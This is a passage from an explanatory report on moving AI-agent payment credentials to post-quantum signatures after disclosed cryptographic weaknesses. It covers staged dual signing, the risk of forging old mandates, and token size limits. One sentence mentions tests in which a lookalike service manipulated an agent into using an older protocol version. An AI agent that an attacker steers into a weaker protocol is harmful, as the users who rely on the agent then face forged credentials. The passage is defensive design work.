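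This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so it isn't public which agent credentials, if any, are affected. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

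US agencies had referred to these discoveries on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to the statement, NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

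The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their plans "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Many organisations had planned to adopt post-quantum encryption before post-quantum signatures, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, whereas a forged signature on an access token is useless once the token has expired. But an attacker who can forge signatures can use them immediately. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing", but still puts encryption first.

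Shops and issuers can't all change on the same day, so they would have to go in stages:

1. Shops update their software so that it can check the new signatures as well as the old.
2. Issuers, users and agents get new keys and sign everything with both methods.
3. Shops start rejecting anything that doesn't have both signatures.
4. Once the new method has proved reliable, everyone drops the old one.

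The protection begins only at stage 3. Until then, a thief who can forge the old signature will leave out the new one, and a shop that accepts either will accept the forgery. A credential also has a label that names its signature method, but the shop needs to decide which check to run from its own list of acceptable methods, not from the label. Otherwise an attacker can name a weak method in the label, much as the lookalike service in Aviv and colleagues' tests got an agent to use an older version of AP2.

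Post-quantum signatures are much bigger than current ones. A common type of signature today takes 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard, takes 2,420. A chain of three delegation tokens needs three signatures, which would take 7,260 bytes, or 9,680 after the usual conversion to text. Access tokens normally travel in headers, and many web servers by default reject a header of more than about 8,000 bytes. Developers would have to change the servers' settings or send the chain another way.

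Some phones, cards and security modules can't run the new methods, and replacing them will probably take longer than changing software. SWIFT's move to signatures took about two years even though SWIFT could set the timetable for its own network, and nobody can set one for every shop, bank and agent provider.

They may also have to change more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum period. The attack affected no production system, and HAWK is not the scheme that NIST recommends organisations move to now. But developers take an unnecessary risk if they build one method permanently into their agent credentials. Valsorda advises non-specialists to make sure they can update things.

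Old mandates need separate treatment because companies may keep them for years in case of a dispute. If the signature method fails in 2028, a dishonest shop could forge a mandate dated 2026, and an arbitrator couldn't tell it from a real one by checking the signature. The company can guard against this by depositing a digest of each mandate with an independent record keeper when the manager signs it. The arbitrator then has to trust the record keeper about the date, so using two record keepers would be safer. Benson raised this need for trust as an objection to timestamps at JPMorgan.
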